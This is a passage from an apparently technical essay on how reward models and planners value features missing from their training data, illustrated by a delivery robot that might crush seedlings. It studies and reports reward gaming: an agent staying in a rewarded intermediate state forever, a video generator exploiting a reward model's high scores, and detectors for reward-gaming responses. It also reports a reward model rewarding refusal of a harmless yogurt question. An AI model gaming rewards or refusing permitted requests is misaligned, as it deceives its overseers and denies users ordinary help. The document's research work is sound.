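Derived values can also lead to double counting. If the robot's planner already predicts the replacement trip, adding a separate −5 for the crushed seedlings counts the same delay twice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how harmful this kind of mistake can be. In its example, an agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a goal that gives a large reward M, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The intermediate state is useful only as a step, so it should give no reward. If the designer gives it even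 M/20, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever. With M at 1,000 and a wait of about 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal gives roughly 1 per step and staying put gives 50. Similarly, a delivery robot rewarded for having a full battery might never leave its charger.

A more ambitious approach is to derive the value from whatever underlies people's preferences. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that at any moment a person attends to some set M of properties, which they call motivationally salient. The person also has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, called a weighing relation. The person likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when

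{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

where ≥ is the weighing relation.

In their example, someone choosing between cakes ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. While thinking only about sweetness, this person prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one. Once the person also considers health, the preference reverses, although the weighing relation has not changed.

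On this account, a customer who has never thought about delivery robots and gardens may already be disposed to rank "slow, seedlings intact" above "fast, seedlings crushed", and the discovery only makes that ranking relevant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the model resembles multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of applied decision analysis, which also represents each option by a list of its properties.

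This picture of people is attractive, but a machine can't use it to calculate the answer. Dietrich and List prove that preferences determine the weighing relation only for combinations that a person could compare while thinking about the relevant properties. If every choice in the training data came from customers who weren't thinking about seedlings, many weighing relations would fit those choices equally well. The robot would have to ask someone who is thinking about seedlings.

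### Learning a prior from other evidence

Evidence about a new feature can come from outside the training data. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) observes that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place already reflects what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been walking around it, and the robot should probably do the same.

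An intact flower bed beside a busy shortcut is similar evidence that people care about it. This supports a prior that leans negative on damaging things people have kept in good condition. The inference is much weaker if people had no reason to step there. For example, if only a small robot can fit through the gap in the hedge, the bed's condition is little evidence of what people would give up to protect it.

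Language models offer a broader source of starting values. Reward models built from them already inherit preferences from their training text, but an engineer can also prompt a language model for a prior explicitly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) generates imaginary outcomes by drawing each feature at random from its possible range, then forms pairs that differ in at most two features. Gemini 3 Pro reads a written specification and picks the better outcome in each pair by majority vote over three attempts. The system then fits weights to these picks.

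Using imaginary routes avoids the problem of constant features, because an imaginary route can crush seedlings even if no real one has. But the answers come from a language model, so if the specification doesn't mention plants, the weight on seedlings will reflect the model's own prediction of what people want.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests what happens when such a guess is wrong. The method starts from a prior reward and learns a correction to it from people's preferences. On simulated robot-arm tasks, a reward written by a language model was the best of three priors. On tasks where simulated bodies learn to move, the language model's reward included the right features (forward speed, upright posture and torso height), but weighted them in a way that rewarded standing still. Learning was slower than with a crude prior that only rewarded an upright torso, because the correction first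 had to cancel part of the language model's reward.

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) measured these errors directly in *Using LLMs for Market Research* by having people and language models choose between products with different features and prices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the amount people would pay for it. For toothpaste, the choices made by a version of GPT-3 gave fluoride a weight of 1.647 and price a weight of −0.484 per dollar, so the estimated value of fluoride was about $3.40. An earlier survey of real consumers had found $3.27.

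Unfamiliar features were harder to value. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave pancake and cucumber toothpaste positive values, while people gave them negative ones. It valued a projector built into a laptop at about $1,074, almost three times the human figure. The newer GPT-4o's estimate of about $333 was much closer. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the errors are out of date, but the errors show that a model can estimate familiar features well and still get the sign wrong for new ones.

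Brand and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on people's choices about existing features. This brought its estimates for new features closer to people's, but only within the same product category and population. When they trained it on laptops and asked about tablets, its estimates for brand, storage and memory became worse, and its estimate for screen size wrongly implied that people dislike larger screens. The model also exaggerated differences between groups. People earning under $50,000 and over $150,000 would pay about the same for a gigabyte of memory, $17.80 and $19.40. Before the extra training, the model's estimates were −$4.40 and $99.60.

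A learned prior therefore works best when people have already valued similar features in similar circumstances. Choices about damage to lawns and hedges would give a better prior for the seedlings than choices about parcel wrapping. An engineer can also compare the language model's estimates with people's for features where both exist, and make the prior wide enough to cover errors as large as the differences between them.

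### Whether the new value can simply be added

So far, each method produces a number that the robot adds to its old formula. As the earlier ice cream delivery showed, that works only if the new feature doesn't change how much the old ones matter. In Dietrich and List's terms, the weighing relation must be separable. For any combinations S₁ and S₂, and any further properties T that neither includes but both could have,

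S₁ ≥ S₂ if and only if S₁ ∪ T ≥ S₂ ∪ T

Dietrich and List assume that a person's preference between two options stays the same when new properties become salient that *neither* option has. They don't in general assume separability, which also requires the preference to stay the same when *both* options have the new properties.

A new feature can even reverse the sign of an old weight. Suppose every training parcel contained a hot meal, and the robot learned that each extra degree in its compartment adds 0.2 to a delivery's value. Now it has to deliver ice cream. Let d be the temperature and let c be 1 for ice cream and 0 for a meal. Adding a term for ice cream gives

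0.2d + kc

Whatever k is, the robot will still prefer a warmer compartment. If each degree actually takes 0.5 from the value of an ice cream delivery, the robot needs a term that multiplies the two features:

0.2d + kc − 0.7dc

The weight on temperature is now 0.2 for meals and −0.5 for ice cream. The difference, −0.7, is a separate term that also needs a starting value, and with ten old features, one new feature could need ten such terms. Engineers usually leave them out for simplicity, which is the same as setting them all to zero.

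Adding a separate term seems more reasonable for the seedlings, because crushing them is probably about as bad on a 6-minute trip as on a 10-minute one.

### A prior for the seedlings

Suppose the delivery company has studied 100 earlier side effects of its robots, from tire marks to blocked driveways, and found that people didn't mind 85 of them at all, minded 12 about as much as a 5-minute delay, and minded 3 about as much as a 30-minute delay. If the robot has no reason to think crushing the seedlings is better or worse than a typical side effect, it can use these frequencies as its prior for v, the value of crushing them.

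| Value of crushing the seedlings | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.12 | −0.6 |
| −30 | 0.03 | −0.9 |

The mean is −1.5, and most of it comes from the three severe cases. This makes the mean uncertain, because 3 cases out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of severe cases anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the rate were 8%, with the extra probability taken from the harmless cases, the mean would be −3.

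If crushing the seedlings has a mean value of −1.5, route A is worth −7 − 1.5p, where p is the probability of crushing them. Route A is then better than route B, which is worth −9, even if the damage is certain. But if the true value is −5, route B is better when p is above 0.4, and if the true value is −30, route B is better when p is above about 0.07.

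## How reward models score features they were not trained on

Suppose the delivery company trains a neural reward model on pairs of written route plans, none of which mention seedlings. The model will still score the first plan that involves driving over seedlings, even though no one chose a starting value for crushed seedlings. That score depends largely on the language model the reward model was built from.

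Most reward models for text start from a pretrained language model, the base model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called its representation. A final layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how training on one pair of texts changes the score of any other text. If training adjusts only the final layer, a single step changes the other text's score by

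ηg × h·(h⁺ − h⁻)

where h is the other text's representation, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the chosen and rejected texts, and η is the step size. The factor g is always positive, and it is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for how prompt a delivery sounds and one for how clumsy. In one training pair, people choose a prompt delivery, (1, 0), over one in which the robot drops the parcel, (0, 1). The difference is (1, −1). If the base model represents a plan to drive over seedlings as (0.2, 0.8), its dot product with this difference is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training on the pair lowers the plan's score. If another base model represents the same plan mainly as a fast route, (0.7, 0.3), the dot product is +0.4, so training on the same pair raises the score.

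The new feature's score therefore depends on which familiar things the base model represents similarly. If part of its representation resembles nothing that differed within the training pairs, training leaves the weights on that part at their initial values, just as the linear learner's data left the weight on seedlings at its prior.

Experiments rarely isolate a feature the reward model was not trained on. Most change the topic or wording of a text, but the qualities that make one answer better than another, such as accuracy or harmlessness, were already in the training data, so these experiments are easier tests than the seedlings would be.

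### Preferences inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Each reward model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

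The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The differences were medium, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten answers they ranked highest, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

These models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preferences and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap shrank during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. Runs with more data ended with smaller gaps, but it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even then, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The same pattern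 appears in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models give these words, before any reward training.

This comes fairly close to testing an absent feature. The preference data surely contain words like "love" and "freedom", but probably very few comparisons that bear on which is greater. The test is limited because it uses mostly one-word answers and the researchers' own models were small.

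A reward model's base model also affects its scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that these models slightly favored answers from their own base model or its relatives, even after the analysis separated them by training data.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared the preferences of several language models over 15 outcomes. Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1 share base weights and differ only in later training, yet their preferences had a correlation of 0.05. Llama's correlation with DeepSeek, which shares none of its weights, was 0.60. This result is in tension with Christian and colleagues' findings but does not directly contradict them, because it comes from language models rather than reward models. It suggests that later training can replace inherited preferences when it covers them thoroughly enough, but nothing replaces an inherited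 preference about a feature that later training never covers.

Even the random seed used in pretraining can affect how a reward model scores unfamiliar data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Pairs whose base models had different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

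### New topics

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tests how far a preference that a reward model learns on one topic extends to others. It trained reward models to prefer harmful advice, using 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, and tested them on 799 pairs covering eight topics. The medical version scored the harmful answer higher in 99% of medical pairs, 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial pairs, but in only 55% of relationship pairs, which is close to chance. Across all eight topics, the medical version scored the harmful answer higher in 88% of pairs and the finance version in 96%.

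From a small set of medical examples, the models had learned something much broader than a rule about medicine. But harmfulness was present in every training pair, so the experiment shows how a known feature transfers to new topics, not how a reward model would score a kind of harm absent from its training data.

Transfer is weaker when the training comparisons have little in common with the new ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained a separate final layer on a fixed Llama model for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, and tested every version on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on two datasets about harmlessness and safety produced reasonably large score gaps between answers but lower accuracy than training on SHP, a dataset of human preferences between Reddit answers. The paper attributes this to connectivity,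 a measure of how well the training comparisons link up with the test comparisons. A large score gap therefore does not show that the training data covered the question.

Accuracy on current benchmarks also varies with the task. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could rank answers to suit users with different preferences, and the best model picked the right answer 49.27% of the time. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. About 90% accuracy is a common requirement for using such judges in training. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 89.7%, and the weakest models scored about 20 points lower. Neither benchmark isolates a feature that was absent from training, because OSReward gives judges a new kind of material and RMGAP mostly varies which known qualities a user cares about.

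### New wording

A reward model should rank texts in roughly the same way after someone rephrases them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewriting to the older benchmark RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors, added quotation marks and extra spaces. These changes were meant to preserve which answer was better. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in some cases falling below chance.

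In the original benchmark's math questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, which shows that part of its original accuracy came from recognizing the format rather than judging the mathematics.

They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The table shows how often this model and an ordinary reward model each ranked the better answer higher.

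| Questions | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, rewritten | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The extra training made the drops smaller everywhere, including for rewrites other than paraphrases. But it also lowered accuracy on the original text, and the ordinary model was still more accurate on safety questions after rewriting.

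Changing the language has a similar effect. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, trained a reward model on English summaries and translated the test material into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts and 65.7% with translated responses.

The changes in these studies preserve meaning, so they don't introduce a new feature. But if extra spaces can change a ranking, an engineer can't assume that the first score for a plan with seedlings reflects the seedlings.

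### Shortcut features

The box around the correct answers is a shortcut, a feature that correlated with quality in the training data but was not part of what made an answer good. The delivery robot example had the same problem, because minutes and battery charge changed together. Preference data contain many such cases.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which one language model wrote all the better answers and another wrote all the worse ones. A simple classifier that used only stylistic features, such as bold text and hash marks, distinguished the two models' answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random answer from one model above a random answer from the other, so 50% is guessing. A reward model trained on the dataset from the second pair could fit it without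 learning anything about the content of an answer.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five shortcuts in reward models' scoring: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. Confident phrasing may be another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a probe for expressed uncertainty to adjust reward models' scores, which changed the top-scoring answer in 257 cases on RewardBench 2. A language model rated the expressed uncertainty of the original top answers at 2.40 out of 10 and that of the new ones at 3.29, so the original scores had tended to favor answers that sounded more confident.

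A shortcut does the most damage when it no longer matches the quality it used to track. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model that gave high scores for refusing to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A second reward model, not used in the training, penalized the same refusals. The problem did not arise on a dataset of truly harmful requests, where refusing is correct.

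Benchmark scores can hide how a reward model scores features it was not trained on. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer is labeled better. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision, so a reward model could get those cases right just by recognizing an apology. In the questions that test precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

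Researchers knew of the problem before most of this work on language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) called it causal confusion and studied it systematically in systems that learn behavior from preferences. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and incomplete observations made it worse. When a system optimized the mistaken reward, it moved into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

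A reward model can also respond to traits that accompany a new feature rather than to the feature itself. A report about crushed seedlings would probably be longer and more apologetic than an ordinary one, and the model could raise its score for either reason.

### High scores far from the data

Nothing in ordinary training requires a reward model to give cautious scores to unfamiliar inputs. *CoRe* (2026) examined a video reward model that had been trained on real footage and was scoring a video generator's output. In the reward model's internal representation, real and generated videos were almost completely separate, with only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbors coming from the other kind. The real videos had scores across the whole range, while the generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones there and got uniformly high scores.

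This is close to a case of absent features, because the reward model had received no supervision in that region. But the generator had been trained to raise the reward model's scores, which pushes it towards the reward model's mistakes. An unfamiliar input that wasn't optimized for a high score might get a more moderate one.

LeVine and colleagues tested how well a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, known as calibration, when words in the responses are randomly inserted, deleted or replaced. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 rankings, about 80 should be correct. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, the text became nonsense, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. Translated responses had a similar effect to lightly changed ones, with an average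 gap between confidence and accuracy of 20%, up from 14.5% for the English originals.

A plan that mentions seedlings is fluent and mostly familiar, so it is much more like lightly changed text than like nonsense. The reward model's confidence may therefore not be low enough to warn the reader.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

So far the reward models have been explicit ones, with a final layer that computes a score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that layer and trains a language model on the preference pairs directly. The result can still act as an implicit reward model, with the score

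β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training made it more likely.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models and several datasets, and concluded that explicit models generalize better. On familiar data the two types were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On unfamiliar data the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

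Razin and colleagues later found that this depends on what changes between training and testing. In one experiment, they trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

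An implicit reward model's score is attached to particular words, so raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues also prove a result for the extreme case of one-word responses that never appeared in training, assuming a fixed base model. An implicit model's accuracy on these responses stays at 50% however long training lasts, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the base model's representations are well organized. The training data may still have contained other words with the same meanings.

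Larger experiments with six language models gave a more mixed picture.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

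Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the wording was new. When the topics were new, implicit models did better after training on chat, and both types were close to chance after training on math. So the 2024 conclusion that explicit models generalize better holds for changes of wording but not for new topics in general.

Razin and colleagues also tested another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models recognized 99.3% of correct routes in new networks, slightly more than the explicit models did, but could not produce any correct routes.

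### Training on many topics at once

Another approach is to train a reward model specifically for transfer. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks to help it do well on new ones. In each round, a language model learns from the current reward model on one topic. The algorithm then checks whether the language model ranks answers on that topic as people do, and adjusts the reward model to improve the match.

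Jia tested meta-learned language models on 22 held-out datasets covering four kinds of Amazon reviews and 18 kinds of Reddit questions. The models correctly ranked 86% of the review pairs and 75% of the question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4 also compared their answers to the Reddit questions with the answers people had preferred. Averaged over the 18 kinds of questions, it favored the meta-learned models' answers 67% of the time, compared with 55% for a language model with ordinary fine-tuning and 60% for the best alternative.

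These numbers are for the language models, which had trained on ordinary text from the held-out topic but not on preferences about it. The method therefore handles a new topic when examples of good answers already exist, but nobody has yet written good route plans involving seedlings.

Later work has moved away from a single reward model that transfers everywhere. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that any fixed set of reward models will degrade when new people have preferences unlike those in training. It proposes a model that adjusts its scores after seeing a small set of the new preferences. The model therefore learns the missing value from people, and the low scores on RMGAP suggest that this is often necessary.

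### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a reward model's score may be unreliable on new inputs, an engineer could try to flag those inputs first. LeVine and colleagues adapted a detector called the energy score, which needs only the scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses to the same prompt:

E = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

A high energy means both scores are low, which the detector treats as a sign of unfamiliar text. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of about −2.3, and scores of −1 and −2 give about 0.7, so the second pair suggests less familiar text.

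The detector was only moderately successful with the translated texts. Its AUROC was 73% for translated responses, 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 60% to 71% of the other.

A deeper weakness of the formula is that it makes the detector depend on the overall level of the scores, which training on comparisons doesn't determine. Both pairs in the example have a score gap of 1, so the reward model makes the same prediction for each, regardless of which pair scores higher overall. The detector would also pass the generated videos in CoRe as familiar, because their scores were high.

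Newer detection methods use the reward model's internal representation or train a separate network. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a response lies from ordinary responses in that representation, adjusting for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. The paper tested this measure on 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a network to make predictions about typical responses and treats a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unusual. The training is inexpensive because it needs prompts but no human preferences.

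Different measures of how unfamiliar a response is to a reward model can give opposite results. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained language models with DPO at several settings of β. As β rose, the responses moved steadily closer to the average of the reward model's training data, which suggests they were becoming more familiar. But disagreement within a group of reward models also steadily increased, which suggests the opposite.

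Detectors can be much more accurate when they are given a specific target. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well language models spot responses that game a reward. The best three had an AUROC of 96%, and two of them, from the Gemini and Qwen families, wrongly flagged only 2.2% and 3.5% of honest responses. The weaker GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35%. But detecting reward gaming is a different task from detecting a new feature. A long and otherwise ordinary plan with one clause about seedlings doesn't game the reward, and it may be close to the training data by any measure of distance. Even if a detector correctly flagged the plan, the engineer would still not know what value to give the seedlings.

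### Testing a reward model on a new feature

Once an engineer has identified the feature, a direct test is more informative than a general detector. For crushed seedlings, it could work as follows:

1. Search the preference data for pairs in which the feature differs, since those already contain evidence about its value. For a strict test, follow the rule in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) and keep every example of the new material out of training, labeling and tuning.
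2. Write at least 100 pairs of plans that differ only in the feature. One plan might drive over some seedlings and the other drive past them, with the same time and nearly the same number of words.
3. Score both plans in every pair and average the gaps. Do the same for pairs that differ only by one minute, so that the gap for seedlings can be expressed in minutes.
4. Repeat this with reward models trained on the same preferences from several base models, using several random seeds for each.
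5. Ask people to choose between the same plans, and compare their choices with the scores.

Language models can write the pairs, but they often change other things as well. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting each text twice. Suppose a plan that crushes seedlings scores 1.0. A language model rewrites it to spare them but also fixes some clumsy phrasing, and the score rises by 0.9 to 1.9. A second rewrite puts the crushed seedlings back but keeps the improved phrasing, and the score falls to 1.5. The gap of 0.4 between the two rewrites is a better estimate of the effect of sparing the seedlings than the original gap of 0.9.

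It also helps to know how much scores change when only irrelevant features change. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) used artificial data in which the relevant features were known. It made eight versions of each of 10,000 preferred answers by changing only irrelevant features, so any change in the score was an error. An engineer can run a similar test by changing the street names in the plans. If that changes scores by 0.5 on average, a seedling gap of 0.4 in a single pair means little, although an average over 100 pairs may still be informative.

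Random seeds can change a reward model's scores even when the base model is the same. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final layers on one fixed Gemma model with the same data. Their scores for a given answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point gap between two answers predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. The differences were not only due to some layers scoring every answer higher.

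*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a practical design for comparing reward models with people. It varied one feature of an answer at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery, and collected judgments from online participants on 100 pairs per feature. Three experts judged the vagueness pairs instead, because these often required specialist knowledge. In one case, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models preferred a vague one. With 100 independent judgments and an 80% majority, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

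If judgments are expensive, the engineer could collect them where they are most useful. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search a large pool of unlabeled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and have a judge decide only those. This ranks reward models efficiently, but the selected cases would exaggerate the average error, so the engineer also needs a random sample to estimate it.

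Suppose the delivery company tests three base models with three random seeds each. The table shows how many minutes of delay lower the score as much as crushing the seedlings does.

| Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The results vary by 2 minutes within each base model and by 12 minutes between the averages for B and C. The preference data were the same throughout, so the penalty comes mainly from the base models. The overall average of 5 minutes is not especially meaningful, because adding a fourth base model could easily change it.

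If people turn out to be evenly split between crushing the seedlings and waiting 8 minutes longer, all nine reward models are wrong. Even if the models had agreed, they could have been wrong, because base models learn from much of the same text. Nine results close to 3 minutes might only reflect how that text usually describes gardens.

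## Acting cautiously while the value is unknown

Suppose roadworks narrow route A, so the delivery robot is now certain to crush the seedlings if it goes that way. The trip still averages 7 minutes, and the robot's prior gives the damage a mean value of −1.5, so route A has an expected value of −8.5. Route B is worth −9. A robot that maximizes expected value takes route A, despite a 3% chance that people mind the damage as much as a 30-minute delay. A robot that plans for the worst value in its prior scores route A at −7 − 30 = −37 and takes route B.

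The first choice depends on the probability of the severe value, which the robot can estimate only roughly. If that probability is 5% instead of 3%, and the harmless value is correspondingly less likely, route A is worth −9.1 and route B also has the higher expected value. Route B overtakes route A at about 4.7%, well inside the range of 0.6% to 8.5% that is consistent with the company's 100 past side effects. A conservative default is a rule for acting under this uncertainty, before anyone has said what the new feature is worth.

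### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her function literally may drive straight into lava. They propose treating the stated reward as evidence about the true one, given the world she had in mind when she wrote it.

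Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w the true weights. A robot that optimized w̃ in her training world would collect some average total of each feature, written φ̃. The model assumes that she tends to write rewards that produce good behavior there, as judged by the true weights:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

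P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Her training world contains no lava, so the robot crosses none there, whatever she writes. The true weight on lava multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so with independent priors its posterior equals its prior, as it did for the seedlings. The robot also ignores any number she wrote for lava, since that number made no difference in the training world.

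Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they sampled a limited set of possible rewards. In the second, they treated the designer as if she had given β demonstrations of the behavior her reward produces, and learned from those.

The robot then draws several sets of weights from the posterior and picks the path that does best under the worst draw. It can use one worst draw for the whole path or find the worst draw separately for each step. Choosing step by step is more cautious and worked better. Each draw then needs to give a low value to only one kind of dangerous terrain, while the whole-path method needs a single draw that gives a low value to all of them.

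The inverse reward design experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot touched lava, as a share of runs. In the easiest condition, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava.

In a second condition, two sensors always indicated the same terrain during training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot could not determine which sensor the reward depended on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

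In the harder conditions, the robot had no lava feature and instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains, a robot using inverse reward design avoided lava about as well as before. When she trained a classifier first and attached rewards to its labels, every method did much worse. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of the three familiar labels, and on most maps there was a fair chance it would label at least one of them as the target.

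That last result matters most for neural reward models, which also represent unfamiliar inputs using familiar features before scoring them. If the learned representation encodes lava as a target, uncertainty about the weights won't make the agent cautious about lava, because it will treat lava like any other target.

The number of draws also matters. If the delivery robot draws ten values for the seedlings from its prior, there is a 74% chance that none of them is −30. It still usually takes route B, because a single draw of −5 lowers route A to −12. But about one time in five, all ten draws are zero, and the robot drives over the bed.

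This rule can make the robot avoid an unfamiliar feature even when it is probably good. Suppose an 8-minute route passes a playground, and the robot thinks entertaining the children is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1. The route's expected value is 0.7, far above route B's −9, but its worst case is −11, so the robot avoids it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a pot of gold and suggest asking the designer questions as a remedy.

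Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) also object, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, that the method assumes the stated reward is correct for the training world, so it does nothing to prevent harm that the designer overlooked there. If the training maps had contained seedlings and the designer had forgotten to penalize crushing them, the robot would infer that she didn't mind.

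### Pessimism with a mentor

Inverse reward design needs a list of features. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do without one. Their agent holds beliefs over complete world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any history of actions. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a chosen share q of its belief, such as 95%.
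2. It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan. The highest such score is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world model and one model of its mentor from its beliefs, and works out how much the mentor would earn. If this beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

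The mentor can be a person or an existing policy that is known to be safe.

The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event, and consider a world model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and pays zero reward forever afterwards. Let m be the prior probability of this model. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that the agent itself causes the event for the first time is at most

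(1 − q)/m

The proof uses a doomsday model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs, so no evidence before then can favor the true model over it. If q is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the doomsday model in its set, and any plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore either finds a better plan or defers to its mentor. Nobody needs to describe the event in advance or be able to recognize it.

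The drawback is extreme caution. If m is one in 1,000 and the designer wants the risk below 1%, q has to be at least 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, because that experience can make the true model, and with it the doomsday model, much more probable.

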